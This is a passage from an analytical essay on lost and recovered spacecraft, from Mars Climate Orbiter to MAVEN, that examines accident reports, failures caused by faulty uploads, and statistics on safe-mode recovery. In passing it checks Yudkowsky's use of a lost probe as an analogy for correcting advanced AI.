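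5. Teams communicated badly. The navigators were isolated, and the spacecraft team did not understand their concerns.
6. The navigation team was too small. The orbiter had one navigator and a team leader, in an operations project running three missions at once.
7. Staff lacked training. The programmers who wrote the thruster software, for instance, did not appreciate the importance of the file's specification.
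8. Apparently nobody tested that software from end to end.

The programming mistake counts as the "root" cause partly because NASA's rules define a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain of events that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), by a group led by Thomas Young, treats errors as inevitable in complex space systems and blames the loss on checks that failed to catch one. The report's view is more useful for asking whether a launched craft can recover, because the mistake was harmless as long as someone could still find it.

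They also blame a lack of money. NASA was then pursuing a policy it called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", and Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander together cost $188 million to develop, slightly less than Mars Pathfinder alone. The assessment team concluded that the pair was underfunded by at least 30 percent.

### Mars Polar Lander

The board published its findings on 10 November 1999, while Mars Polar Lander was still on its way. JPL added navigators to the lander's team and asked more than 50 senior experts to work through the ways the landing could fail. On 3 December the lander turned to face the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. It should have landed twelve minutes later. Neither the lander nor Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that travelled with it, made contact.

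JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the lander probably switched off its engines too early. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. Tests showed that the sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded, which happened several kilometres up. The software had a persistence filter, like those described earlier for fault monitors, but it required only two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals lasted that long. With three legs, at least one false signal was almost certain to get through.

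The programmers had intended the software to ignore touchdown signals until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. Instead it remembered the earlier signal, and would have acted on it as soon as the check began at 40 metres. The lander would then have been falling at 13 metres per second. Under Martian gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

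instead of the intended 2.4.

A test before launch could have revealed the flaw, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during the test. According to NASA, engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

JPL's experts came even closer. Their list of possible failures, completed before the landing, included a premature touchdown signal, but they were satisfied with Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software. If they had asked for a demonstration instead, a software patch might have been possible, because the lander was still accepting commands. But their final report is dated 1 December, which would have left two days to write, test and send the patch.

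JPL's board had "little doubt" about the probable cause, but stressed that no flight data confirmed it. The board considered 33 possible failures of the lander and rated seven as plausible, meaning that it could not rule them out from the design, tests or flight data. The other plausible failures included landing on terrain the craft could not survive, a shift in its centre of mass as propellant moved between its tanks, and a parachute that settled on top of it.

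The last tracking data rule out a repeat of the orbiter's fate. JPL reconstructed the lander's angle of entry as 13.10 degrees below the horizontal, against a target of 13.25 and a tolerance of 0.94. There is no later evidence, and NASA's assessment team notes that nobody can tell whether the lander got as far as firing its descent engines. If it did, the tests show that the software would almost certainly have destroyed it.

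The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* left out that "if" when it reported that a software flaw "almost certainly" caused the failure. The assessment team had used those words only on the condition that the lander had already survived the heat of entry, opened its parachute and separated from it.

### Losses without telemetry

Mars Polar Lander sent no telemetry during its descent because its managers had decided to spend nothing on equipment that did not directly help it to land. Senior managers at JPL and NASA agreed. JPL calls the decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme, since the next lander would inherit the design without anyone knowing what had gone wrong. A transmitter would not have saved the lander, but with its data engineers would have known which of the seven plausible failures to fix.

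Controllers had lost contact with Mars Observer in a similar way six years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, cites this loss when he compares making advanced AI safe with launching a space probe that nobody can reach afterwards. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, the craft began to pressurise its propellant tanks. This involved firing small explosive valves, and controllers had switched off the radio transmitter to protect it from the shock. They never heard from the craft again.

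An independent board under Timothy Coffey of the US Naval Research Laboratory found no conclusive evidence for any one cause, but judged the most probable to be a burst line on the fuel side of the propulsion system. Oxidiser had probably leaked past valves during the eleven-month cruise and collected in the tubing, where it reacted with fuel as the pressure rose. The leak from the burst line would have set the craft spinning and led to the fault protection failures described earlier. The board did not rule out other causes, including a short circuit in the power supply. Because the radio was off during the riskiest operation of the flight, the board had to rely on the design, ground tests and the timing of the silence.

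Schiaparelli, a European test lander, shows how much difference telemetry makes. It crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, but it transmitted during its descent, and the spacecraft that had carried it to Mars recorded the signal. The inquiry by the European Space Agency (ESA) could therefore follow the failure almost step by step:

1. The parachute opened, and the lander swung faster than engineers had predicted.
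2. The sensor that measured its rotation reached the top of its range for about a second.
3. The guidance software assumed that the lander was turning at that maximum rate for the whole period. This put its estimate of the craft's orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.
4. The software combined this orientation with the radar's distance to the ground and calculated a negative altitude.
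5. Since the lander appeared to be below the surface, the software released the parachute and fired the braking engines for only three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres.

In the fourth step, the software converts the slanting radar distance into a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the craft's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes a height of −3.6 kilometres. No check on board rejected this impossible result.

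Engineers reproduced the sequence in simulations, so the inquiry was confident about what the software did. It was less sure why the lander had swung so fast under its parachute, and criticised the modelling of the parachute's behaviour. ESA also blamed the software's handling of a saturated sensor and weaknesses in the design's fault tolerance.

| Craft | Data from the critical period | Finding | Certainty |
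|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Observer, 1993 | None, transmitter switched off | Burst fuel line | Most probable of several causes |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Tracking until it passed behind Mars, and the faulty files on Earth | Wrong units put it too low | Cause established, exact end unknown |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | None, no transmission by design | Engines shut down early | Probable, with no flight data to confirm it |
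| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Telemetry during the descent | Wrong estimate of orientation and altitude | Sequence established, swinging less well explained |

Mars Climate Orbiter also went silent, and NASA could not tell whether it broke up in the atmosphere or went into orbit around the Sun. The cause is nonetheless firmly established because the mistake was in files on Earth. Investigators could correct the units, rerun the calculation and get an altitude that the craft was unlikely to survive.

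### The Huygens receiver

Engineers found an equally serious fault in the Huygens mission almost five years before it mattered. Huygens was an ESA probe that travelled to Saturn aboard Cassini. It could make only one descent through the atmosphere of the moon Titan, during which it would send its measurements to a receiver on Cassini for relay to Earth.

Cassini's receiver could not handle the Doppler shift in the signal from Huygens. As Cassini flew towards Titan, it would meet the probe's radio waves at a faster rate than Huygens sent them. The designers had allowed for the resulting rise in the signal's frequency but overlooked that the data would also arrive faster. At a closing speed of 5.5 kilometres per second, the data rate rises by about 18 parts in a million, from 8,192 bits per second to 8,192.15. That was enough to put the data outside the narrow range in which the receiver could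 separate one bit from the next, and much of it would have been garbled.

No test before launch had reproduced this shift in full. In February 2000 Boris Smeds, an ESA engineer, ran a more demanding test of the link than his colleagues had planned. An antenna in California sent Cassini an imitation of the probe's signal, including the Doppler shift, and the receiver failed to decode it properly.

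Engineers could not change the relevant receiver settings after launch, but they could change Cassini's route. A joint ESA and NASA team had the craft release Huygens later than planned and pass Titan at a distance of about 60,000 kilometres instead of 1,200. On the new path Cassini moved mostly across the line of sight to the probe, which greatly reduced the Doppler shift. The same geometry had hidden Mars Climate Orbiter's error from its navigators. The new route used some of Cassini's spare propellant and delayed the descent by seven weeks, to 14 January 2005.

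Cassini received data throughout the descent and for more than an hour after Huygens landed, but the mission lost one of its two radio channels to a different mistake. Cassini's command sequence lacked an instruction to switch on part of the equipment for that channel, and nobody noticed until the descent was under way, by which time it was too late to correct. Most of the data went out on both channels, so the mission lost only about half of the pictures and a wind experiment. Radio telescopes on Earth largely replaced the wind data by receiving the probe's signal directly.

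### Which conditions held

| Fault | Noticed? | Time to act? | Path for corrections? | Remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Symptoms from April, cause only after the loss | Five months, then hours | Open until the automatic sequence took over | Correct the file and adjust the course |
| Mars Observer, if the probable cause is right | No | Months while oxidiser leaked, very little after the rupture | Open before the rupture, apparently lost after it | Unclear, and probably none after the rupture |
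| Mars Polar Lander, if the probable cause is right | Listed as a possibility and dismissed | Eleven months of flight, two days after the experts' report | Open until entry | Probably a patch |
| Schiaparelli | No | Years before the landing, seconds during it | None from Earth during the descent | A software check, had someone added one |
| Huygens receiver | Yes, in a deliberate test | Almost five years | Closed to the receiver, open to Cassini's engines | A new flight path |

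Mars Climate Orbiter and Huygens are the most closely comparable cases. Both missions were operating with an unrecognised fault and a fixed deadline, and a change of trajectory was enough to deal with either fault. Huygens' engineers looked for problems while they still had years left, and their test gave a clear result. The orbiter's navigators saw an ambiguous discrepancy but never ran a test to resolve it, although the data they needed were already on Earth.

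As in any Mars landing, help from Earth could not have reached Schiaparelli in time once the descent had begun. Every chance to save it came earlier, when engineers could have questioned their parachute model or tested the software with a saturated sensor.

### Accident reports as evidence

Accident reports are strongest when explaining how a failure happened, if physical or digital evidence survives. Their claims about what would have prevented the loss are weaker, because nobody can rerun the mission. NASA's board is fairly careful about this and mostly writes that a better procedure "may" or "might" have helped.

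Such a report also picks out the clues that led to the accident, which makes them look more obvious than they were. The orbiter's navigators saw these clues while they were dealing with faulty files and with unrelated problems on Mars Global Surveyor. Pathfinder's engineers had seen unexplained resets before landing and gave them low priority, which turned out to be the right decision. If the orbiter had survived, leaving its discrepancies unresolved might now seem sensible too. We cannot judge how strong a warning they were without knowing how many similar puzzles other teams ignored without harm, and an investigation of one loss does not gather that information.

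The causes an investigation lists also depend on its task. The board investigating the orbiter's loss had less than four weeks and concentrated on causes that could also threaten Mars Polar Lander, so its list of eight is neither complete nor ranked.

Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on several of them, which is understandable in a small field. John Casani of JPL chaired the laboratory's reviews of the losses and advised the independent assessment team. Robert Sackheim, a propulsion specialist, served on NASA's board for the orbiter and JPL's board for the lander. He also advised the assessment team.

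NASA's assessment team compared three missions that succeeded with three that failed, which helps guard against hindsight bias. The successful Mars missions had larger margins and better-staffed project offices. But Deep Space 1, a technology mission that also succeeded, had an inexperienced project manager and serious early problems, like those a report on a failure might describe. It could also drop some of its goals and postpone its launch, which a Mars mission usually can't do without missing its launch opportunity.

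Mars Polar Lander is an unusual test of how well experts can find faults without hindsight. In October 1999, the board investigating the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter reviewed the lander for problems that might still destroy it. The board made eight observations, including a warning that cold thrusters might misfire, which led JPL to re-examine the thrusters' heaters. None concerned the touchdown sensors. After the landing failed, JPL's review board took less than four months to identify the sensor software as the probable cause, even though it had no data from the descent.

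## Spacecraft lost through the commands meant to maintain them

A timely command from Earth might have saved Mars Climate Orbiter, but commands have also ended missions that were going well. In November 1982, when the Viking 1 lander was in its seventh year on Mars, engineers sent it an update to protect its ageing batteries and never heard from it again.

### Viking 1's batteries and antenna

NASA planned for Viking 1 to work for 90 days after it landed on 20 July 1976. From March 1979 it ran largely by itself, storing pictures and weather readings and sending them to Earth about once a week. It used a high-gain antenna, whose narrow beam had to point at Earth, and engineers had loaded a program to keep it pointed there until 1994.

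One of the lander's two command receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the high-gain antenna. Commands to the lander and data from it therefore both relied on the program that pointed this antenna (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

By January 1982 three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. Engineers tried to restore them with deep discharges, but in one case 80 percent of the gain disappeared within four months. After a review by battery specialists in August, the team decided to charge the batteries less often and to discharge them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. Controllers sent the new routine from the antenna in Canberra on 19 November. The lander should then have transmitted, but no signal came.

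The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. About a week later, it found a more serious problem. The new battery routine had overwritten the antenna's pointing parameters in memory, so the lander was using battery-charging data to point its antenna.

Engineers put those numbers into an old simulation of the lander to work out where the antenna was pointing. The antenna was probably still moving on schedule, but it would point at Earth only by chance. They raised the power of the transmitter on Earth to 80 kilowatts, compared with 10 for an ordinary session in September. An antenna picks up some signal from outside its main beam, and the engineers calculated that their commands should still arrive 10 to 25 times stronger than the receiver needed.

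During the rescue attempt, operators left a required string of bits out of three transmissions, which made them useless. Loading each command by hand took two minutes, so engineers wrote software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. In one session in February 1983, they sent 312 commands. The lander did not respond, and NASA ended the mission in March.

In January 1982, engineers had installed a backup program on Viking 1 so that data would keep coming if the lander lost its last receiver. The program would make the lander transmit by itself if about two months passed without a command, but it used the same antenna and pointing parameters. Mudgway's log records two automatic transmissions due in February 1983, and the network detected neither. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gives 5 May as the first date for one, so the two accounts differ on when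 the program would have acted.

Before sending commands, the network's controllers read back the bits loaded at the antenna and compared them with the ones the project had supplied. This check catches copying errors but not errors in the routine itself. Comparing the routine's memory addresses with a list of those already in use would have exposed the overlap. Running the routine through the old simulation before sending it would probably have exposed it too.

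### How Yudkowsky's account compares with NASA's records

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses Viking 1 to argue that being able to send updates to a distant probe does not make it accessible. He is right about the update's purpose and its main effect, which was to misdirect the antenna, but several details of his account differ from Mudgway's report.

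According to Mudgway, the update overwrote the antenna-pointing parameters, and engineers assumed the program itself was still running, so they could try to predict the antenna's movements. Yudkowsky writes that the update overwrote the software. The antenna was meant to point directly at Earth, because controllers had switched off one Viking orbiter in 1978 and the other in August 1980, but Yudkowsky says it no longer pointed at the orbiter.

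He states as a fact that the lander could receive no further updates, but the engineers were less sure. They expected some commands to get through, and also considered a tripped power switch and a stuck antenna as possible faults. The lander never transmitted again, so nobody could confirm which of these problems it had.

Yudkowsky leaves out the most important difference, which is that one of the lander's receivers had already failed. The update was so damaging partly because that failure had left the lander with only one way to receive commands.

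The date is also uncertain. Yudkowsky and NASA's Viking 1 page give 11 November, while Citizendium's *Viking 1* gives 13 November. Mudgway's date of 19 November is better supported, because his report dates from the following May and includes a log of each session. The earlier dates may refer to the last successful contact. Citizendium says the lander operated for 2,245 sols, and Mudgway's schedule lists a session on sol 2245, about 12 November, a week before the faulty update.

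### Phobos 1's missing character

The Soviet Union lost Phobos 1 in 1988 while the probe was on its way to Mars. According to Mehta's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors*, on 29 August controllers uploaded software that was missing a single character. The mistake started a steering test that engineers normally ran only on Earth, and the test switched off the thrusters that controlled the craft's orientation. Phobos 1 could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down. Controllers lost contact on 2 September.

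Green's *Phobos 1 lost* describes the typing error slightly differently, as turning a routine command into one to shut down attitude control. Both accounts are short and second-hand, so the details are less certain than those of the American and Japanese losses.

Either of two precautions could have saved the probe. If engineers had removed the test program before launch, as they were supposed to, the missing character could not have started the test. The operating system could also have refused a command that switched off attitude control in flight, but Mehta says it had no such safeguard.

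### Mars Global Surveyor's five-month delay

Phobos 1 failed within days of the faulty upload, but Mars Global Surveyor operated normally for five months after receiving a faulty upload of its own. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to a correction that was barely necessary.

The orbiter had a main control system and a spare, and engineers meant to keep their settings identical. One setting determined where the craft would point its high-gain antenna in an emergency. In September 2005 operators updated this setting on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but engineers found it later when they read out the full memory, and in June 2006 they sent a command to remove it.

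That command had the wrong memory addresses. It damaged two settings at once:

- It disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn.
- It corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

Neither error had any visible effect until 2 November, when controllers sent an ordinary command to move the panels and keep the craft from overheating. The loss followed within hours:

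1. With no limits in place, one panel turned until it hit its mechanical stop.
2. The fault protection treated the panel as stuck and put the craft into its emergency mode.
3. In the orientation that this mode chose, one of the two batteries lay in direct sunlight and overheated.
4. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery.
5. The other battery could not supply the whole craft, and both were flat within about 12 hours.

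The craft would have needed help from Earth during those hours, but the second error had turned its antenna away. Controllers had one 13-minute contact on 2 November. They saw numerous alarms, but the telemetry showed the panel turning freely on its backup controller and gave no sign of immediate danger. They called in engineers at once. At the next contact, two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. Other equipment on Earth had recorded a faint signal from the craft, but the team did not discover this until the following week.

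NASA's board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. A full memory readout had revealed the harmless difference between the two systems. After the June command, the team had five months to take another readout and compare it with the intended settings, which would have revealed the harmful differences. The command link worked throughout, so engineers could have repaired both settings in a routine session.

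The board also noted that NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget as the mission aged. It found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. NASA describes the whole chain of events as only likely, because the craft sent no data after the first contact on 2 November.

### Hitomi's reversed thrusters

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, was destroyed by its safe mode on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) had unwittingly sent it faulty thruster settings four weeks earlier.

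Extending a long boom in orbit changed how the telescope's mass was distributed, so its thrusters needed new settings. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) explains that a contractor's operator calculated them by copying numbers from one software tool into another. The operator did not know that every negative number had to be changed to a positive one. Engineers had built both tools for their own use during development, and nobody had written a manual.

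The software uses the settings to calculate how long to fire each thruster to turn the craft. In JAXA's example, which uses simplified numbers, the craft is spinning in the positive direction around one axis, and the software commands a push of 100 in the negative direction to slow it down. The software calculates a firing time for each of the four thrusters, then subtracts the shortest time from all four to save fuel.

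| Thruster | Firing time with correct settings | Calculated with wrong signs | After subtracting the shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

With the correct settings, the shortest time is zero, so the subtraction changes nothing, and thrusters 2 and 4 slow the spin. With the wrong signs, the shortest time is −100. Subtracting it leaves thrusters 1 and 3 firing, which push the craft the other way and make it spin faster. The same happens around all three axes.

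A simulator would have shown that Hitomi's new thruster settings were wrong. One of the contractor's staff verbally asked another to run it, but did not make clear that the new settings needed checking. JAXA did not notice that the check had not been done and ordered the upload on 28 February. The settings did no harm for 27 days because Hitomi normally turned with reaction wheels instead of thrusters.

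A separate fault brought the thrusters into use. After a planned turn on 26 March, the star tracker briefly lost its lock on the stars. As a result, the software wrongly estimated that the craft was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour, and the wheels set it turning at about that rate to compensate. When the star tracker recovered, its readings differed from the software's estimate of the craft's orientation by more than one degree, and designers had programmed the software to reject such readings as noise.

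The unwanted rotation was slow, about one turn in 17 hours, but because the craft was in the wrong orientation, it could not shed the momentum building up in its wheels. As the wheels neared their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters, which accelerated the spin until the solar panels and the boom broke off. The weakest joints could withstand a spin of about 90 degrees per second, some 15,000 times the original rate. JAXA estimates that the craft broke up at about 10:37 a.m. Japanese time. Telemetry had shown the wrong orientation and low power since 5:49 a.m.

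Hitomi carried a Sun sensor that could have detected the error, but its designers did not let the software use it to decide when to enter safe mode. The telescope normally worked at some angles outside the sensor's field of view, and the designers feared that relying on it would interrupt the science needlessly. JAXA's analysis suggests that a sensor with a wider view would have triggered a different safe mode, which used the wheels. Hitomi might then have survived even with the wrong thruster settings.

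### SOHO's return

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint NASA and ESA spacecraft, survived a similar series of mistakes in 1998. It watches the Sun from a position about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. It had just completed its planned two-year mission, and engineers had changed its software to extend the spacecraft's life.

The changes contained errors. ASK Magazine's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) reports that one made the fault detection on a gyroscope twenty times too sensitive, which repeatedly sent SOHO into its emergency mode. In this mode, the craft uses a Sun sensor to guide its thrusters and turn itself back towards the Sun (ESA, *SOHO spacecraft observations interrupted*, 1998). Controllers found this error but missed a second one, which had left another gyroscope switched off. They tried to recalibrate that gyroscope although it was not spinning, and the craft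 fired its thrusters in response to false readings. According to Furniss, an official investigation also criticised "an erroneous decision" to disable part of the failure detection.

SOHO spun out of control and stopped transmitting on 25 June. Its solar panels no longer faced the Sun, so its batteries drained, and without power it could not receive commands. The investigators concluded that errors on the ground had caused the loss and that nothing on board had malfunctioned (ESA, 1998).

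SOHO's orbit gave controllers a chance to recover it. A spinning object tends to keep its axis pointing in the same direction, so the angle of sunlight on the craft would change as it travelled round the Sun. ESA said soon after the loss that the solar panels might receive enough light within a few weeks to charge the batteries. On 23 July astronomers located the craft by bouncing a radar signal off it from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. SOHO responded to a radio transmission on 3 August and sent telemetry on 8 August. Its fuel had frozen, so controllers thawed it gradually before firing the thrusters on 16 September to stop the spin and turn the craft back towards the Sun.

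### Voyager 2's two ways back

In July 2023 controllers sent Voyager 2 planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna about two degrees away from Earth. As with Viking 1, the mistake cut off both commands and data. Engineers used the most powerful transmitter in Canberra to send a command to turn the antenna back. Enough of the signal reached the craft, and contact resumed in early August, about two weeks after the error.

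NASA could also have waited for Voyager 2 to realign its antenna with Earth, which it does automatically several times a year and was next due to do in October. The mistaken command had not changed that program, so the craft would probably have restored contact even if no signal from Earth had reached it.

Viking 1's engineers also tried sending a stronger signal, but they had much less information. They did not know for certain where the lander's antenna was pointing or whether its computer still had power. The lander had no second program that could find Earth without the lost parameters.

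### Routes that the bad command had not touched

| Craft | Mistake | Time from upload to loss of contact | What could have restored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1, 1982 | Battery routine written over pointing data | Immediate | Stronger signal and automatic transmissions, both through the misdirected antenna |
| Phobos 1, 1988 | Missing character | 4 days at most | No known route |
| Mars Global Surveyor, 2006 | Wrong memory addresses | 5 months | Emergency antenna setting, corrupted by the same upload |
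| Hitomi, 2016 | Wrong signs in thruster settings | 27 days | Safe mode, which used the wrong settings |
| SOHO, 1998 | Faulty software changes and decisions | Weeks or more | Sunlight returning to the panels, with a working receiver |
| Voyager 2, 2023 | Wrong pointing command | Immediate | Stronger signal, and a separate realignment program |

Both surviving craft had a way to regain contact that the mistake had left intact. On the other four, the mistake had disabled or weakened the means of restoring control, or the craft had none. A backup therefore has to be independent of the particular error. Viking 1's automatic transmissions did not depend on its receiver, the part engineers worried about, but they used the same antenna. Likewise, a command-loss timer cannot restore contact if every antenna setting it tries is wrong.

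Six well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and two of them fit the pattern only loosely. Hitomi's radio worked normally in its last contacts, so it needed a safe mode with correct settings, and a second radio would not have helped. SOHO could be recovered largely because of its orbit. Phobos 1 also lost power when its panels turned from the Sun, but it never recovered, so sunlight will not always revive a drifting craft.

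Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi also show why such errors can stay hidden. In each case the upload damaged settings that the craft used only in an emergency, so the damage didn't show in normal operation and became apparent only when the craft needed those settings.

### The risk in each repair

The system for sending corrections to a spacecraft can fail, both on board and among the people and tools that prepare the commands. A spacecraft can lose part of this system and keep working without interruption, as Viking 1 did when its first receiver failed. Operators then have fewer ways to correct the next mistake.

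Every use of the path also carries some risk of breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one upload in 5,000 permanently cuts off the craft, and that controllers send one a week for ten years. The chance of losing the craft this way is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^520 ≈ 10 percent

The true figure for ordinary commands must be far lower. Mudgway reports that the Deep Space Network sent 269,500 commands in support of the two Viking orbiters, and both kept working until they had used up almost all the gas that controlled their orientation. But most commands only trigger something a craft is already programmed to do. The uploads that led to the loss of Viking 1, Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi changed stored values that other programs relied on, and a wrong stored value stays in place until somebody finds it.

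The risk of sending an upload should be weighed against the risk of not sending it. Viking 1's batteries were failing, and the lander would probably have stopped working well before 1994 without intervention, so changing the charging routine was a reasonable decision, though engineers carried it out badly. Hitomi's thrusters also needed new settings once the boom was out. But the difference between Mars Global Surveyor's two control systems was harmless, so engineers gained nothing by correcting it and would have been safer leaving it alone.

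Reading the memory back after an upload would have revealed the misplaced values on Mars Global Surveyor, and on Viking 1 if the lander could still have transmitted. It might not have helped with Hitomi, because the spacecraft received the wrong numbers exactly as the operator had typed them. To find that error, engineers needed to test the safe mode with the new settings, and they had a simulator for this.

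## Failure and recovery rates across many missions

Estimating how often spacecraft recover from faults requires a full list of faults, including the ones that engineers fixed within two days. The rescues and losses described so far cannot provide that estimate, because missions tend to become well known when something unusual happens to them.

### How often probes enter safe mode

Travis Imken, an engineer at JPL, and his colleagues compiled a list of 240 times that interplanetary spacecraft entered safe mode. The list covers 21 spacecraft, starting with Galileo. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses it to model how often a spacecraft enters safe mode and how long it takes to resume work.

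They fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for the time until something fails. With their values, the chance that the next safe mode comes within t days of the last one is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t ÷ 228)^0.87)

This gives an 80 percent chance of entering safe mode within 400 days. The average gap between safe modes is about 245 days, so a probe has roughly three every two years. The exponent is below 1, so the risk is highest soon after a safe mode and then declines, possibly because engineers do not always find the cause the first time. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) explains why these figures matter for probes with electric engines, which may have to thrust for months without a break. Such a probe has about a 60 percent chance of entering safe mode in its first 200 days.

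Just over 70 percent of recoveries take 72 hours or less, including the wait for the next scheduled contact, the diagnosis and the signal's travel time. A curve that splits the recoveries into two groups fits the times better than a curve with one group. In the two-group curve, about 5 percent of recoveries cluster around nine days, and the rest typically take about two days.

These figures show how long recoveries took, not how often they succeeded, but the list does set a minimum for the share of safe modes that spacecraft survived. Each of the 21 spacecraft could be lost only once, so at most 21 of the 240 safe modes ended a mission, and at least 91 percent did not. The true share must be higher, because some of the spacecraft were still working when Imken compiled the list.

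The list leaves out some of the most dangerous moments. For three Mars landers and one failed Mars orbiter, it covers only the cruise to the planet. The analysis also assumes that no safe mode sets off another.

Spacecraft can recover from some of the software faults behind such events without diagnosing them. In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) sorted faults from 18 JPL missions by how they behave. A *Bohrbug* is easy to isolate and remove during testing. A *Mandelbug* seems to behave chaotically, so testers often miss it, but repeating the operation may get past it. Pathfinder's resets fit the second description, since the team struggled to reproduce them and a restart cleared the error each time. The faults most likely to escape testing are therefore often those that an automatic restart can handle.

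### Surviving twenty faults in a row

A high rate of recovery from single faults can still leave a mission with a substantial risk of loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spacecraft suffers 20 serious faults and recovers from each with a probability of 0.99. If the faults are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Engineers succeed 99 times out of 100, but nearly one such mission in five still ends in a loss. A small change in the success rate would change the loss rate a lot.

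| Chance of recovering from each fault | Chance of surviving all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 |

Two people can therefore read the same record and disagree about how repairable spacecraft are if one counts faults and the other counts missions.

The calculation also assumes that one fault does not make the next harder to fix. That assumption failed badly on Lunar Trailblazer.

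### Lunar Trailblazer

Lunar Trailblazer was a small NASA orbiter designed to map water on the Moon. It launched on 26 February 2025, and controllers lost contact with it the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces the loss to several errors that made one another worse.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Voltage limit set too low | False alarms, each of which triggered a fault response |
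| Wrong sign in the commands that safe mode used to point the solar panels | Panels faced directly away from the Sun |
| Unreliable fault protection between the computer and the power system | Repeated resets of the power system |
| Correct panel position not saved in permanent memory | Each reset turned the panels away again |
| Wrong radio settings after a reset | No commands in and no telemetry out |

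Engineers found and corrected the pointing error, but the next reset undid the correction. Controllers could see the craft's carrier signal for about four hours. They had prepared commands to turn the panels towards the Sun, along with files to correct safe mode and the voltage limit, but the radio did not accept them. The third time the radio came up after a reset, its settings were right, but the battery ran down within five minutes.

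The team had noticed the fault and prepared a remedy, but could not apply it until almost no time remained. The board judged that engineers could have recovered from any one of these errors given enough time. Multiplying separate recovery probabilities would have made the craft look much safer than it was, because each fault used up time and power the team needed for the others.

The team could have caught the first two errors before launch. A power specialist had worked out the correct voltage limit during development, but nobody put it into the final software. The sign error arose because engineers had defined each panel's axis in the wrong direction. A complete test of the panels with the final flight software should have exposed it, but the team never ran one.

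The mission also had no formal team for responding to faults, relied heavily on students at the consoles, and had so few specialists that some worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch. Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, has long experience with deep space missions, but this design was new to it. Its junior engineers had too little support from senior ones, and the posts of chief engineer and flight software lead were vacant for long periods. Sorting missions by company would count this loss against an experienced builder, even though the team was in many respects doing the job for the first time.

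Lunar Trailblazer belonged to a low-cost class of missions for which NASA accepts more risk. NASA JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* describes the oversight rules for these missions as less stringent. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) puts the mission's cost at $72 million. In it, Scott Hubbard, a former NASA centre director, objects that the extra risk was supposed to mean less precise science, not the loss of everything.

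### MAVEN

NASA's orbiter MAVEN had studied the atmosphere of Mars for 11 years. All its systems were working normally when it passed behind the planet on 6 December 2025, but NASA's antennas detected no signal when it came out. Engineers later found a fragment of telemetry in recordings from other receivers. The fragment showed that the craft was in safe mode and spinning unusually fast.

*NASA Ends MAVEN Mars Mission After Six Months of Silence* (Shah, 2026) gives the spin rate as 2.7 turns per minute and reports that the batteries drained over several hours. NASA announced on 3 June 2026 that its review board considered the craft unrecoverable. The board had not established what started the spin. NASA had still not published a cause by 28 October but expected to release a report before the end of the year, according to Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte*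 (2026).

A study of whether missions met their goals would count MAVEN as a success, because it completed its planned one-year mission and then worked for another decade, but a study of spacecraft lost to faults would count it as a loss. Exame counts it as a loss, reporting that NASA has lost a Mars orbiter during routine operations twice this century. The other was Mars Global Surveyor, which had also operated far beyond its original mission.

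### Satellites near Earth

Older satellites suffered many failures and mostly survived them. Timmins (1975), in *A study of total space life performance of GSFC spacecraft*, counted 449 malfunctions on 57 spacecraft from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and classed 248 of them as failures. For 39 of the craft, Timmins could compare performance in space with tests on the ground. The averages per spacecraft were:

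| Period | Failures |
|---|---|
| System tests on the ground | 12 |
| First day in space | 0.9 |
| First month in space | 1.7 |
| Whole life in space | 5.0 |

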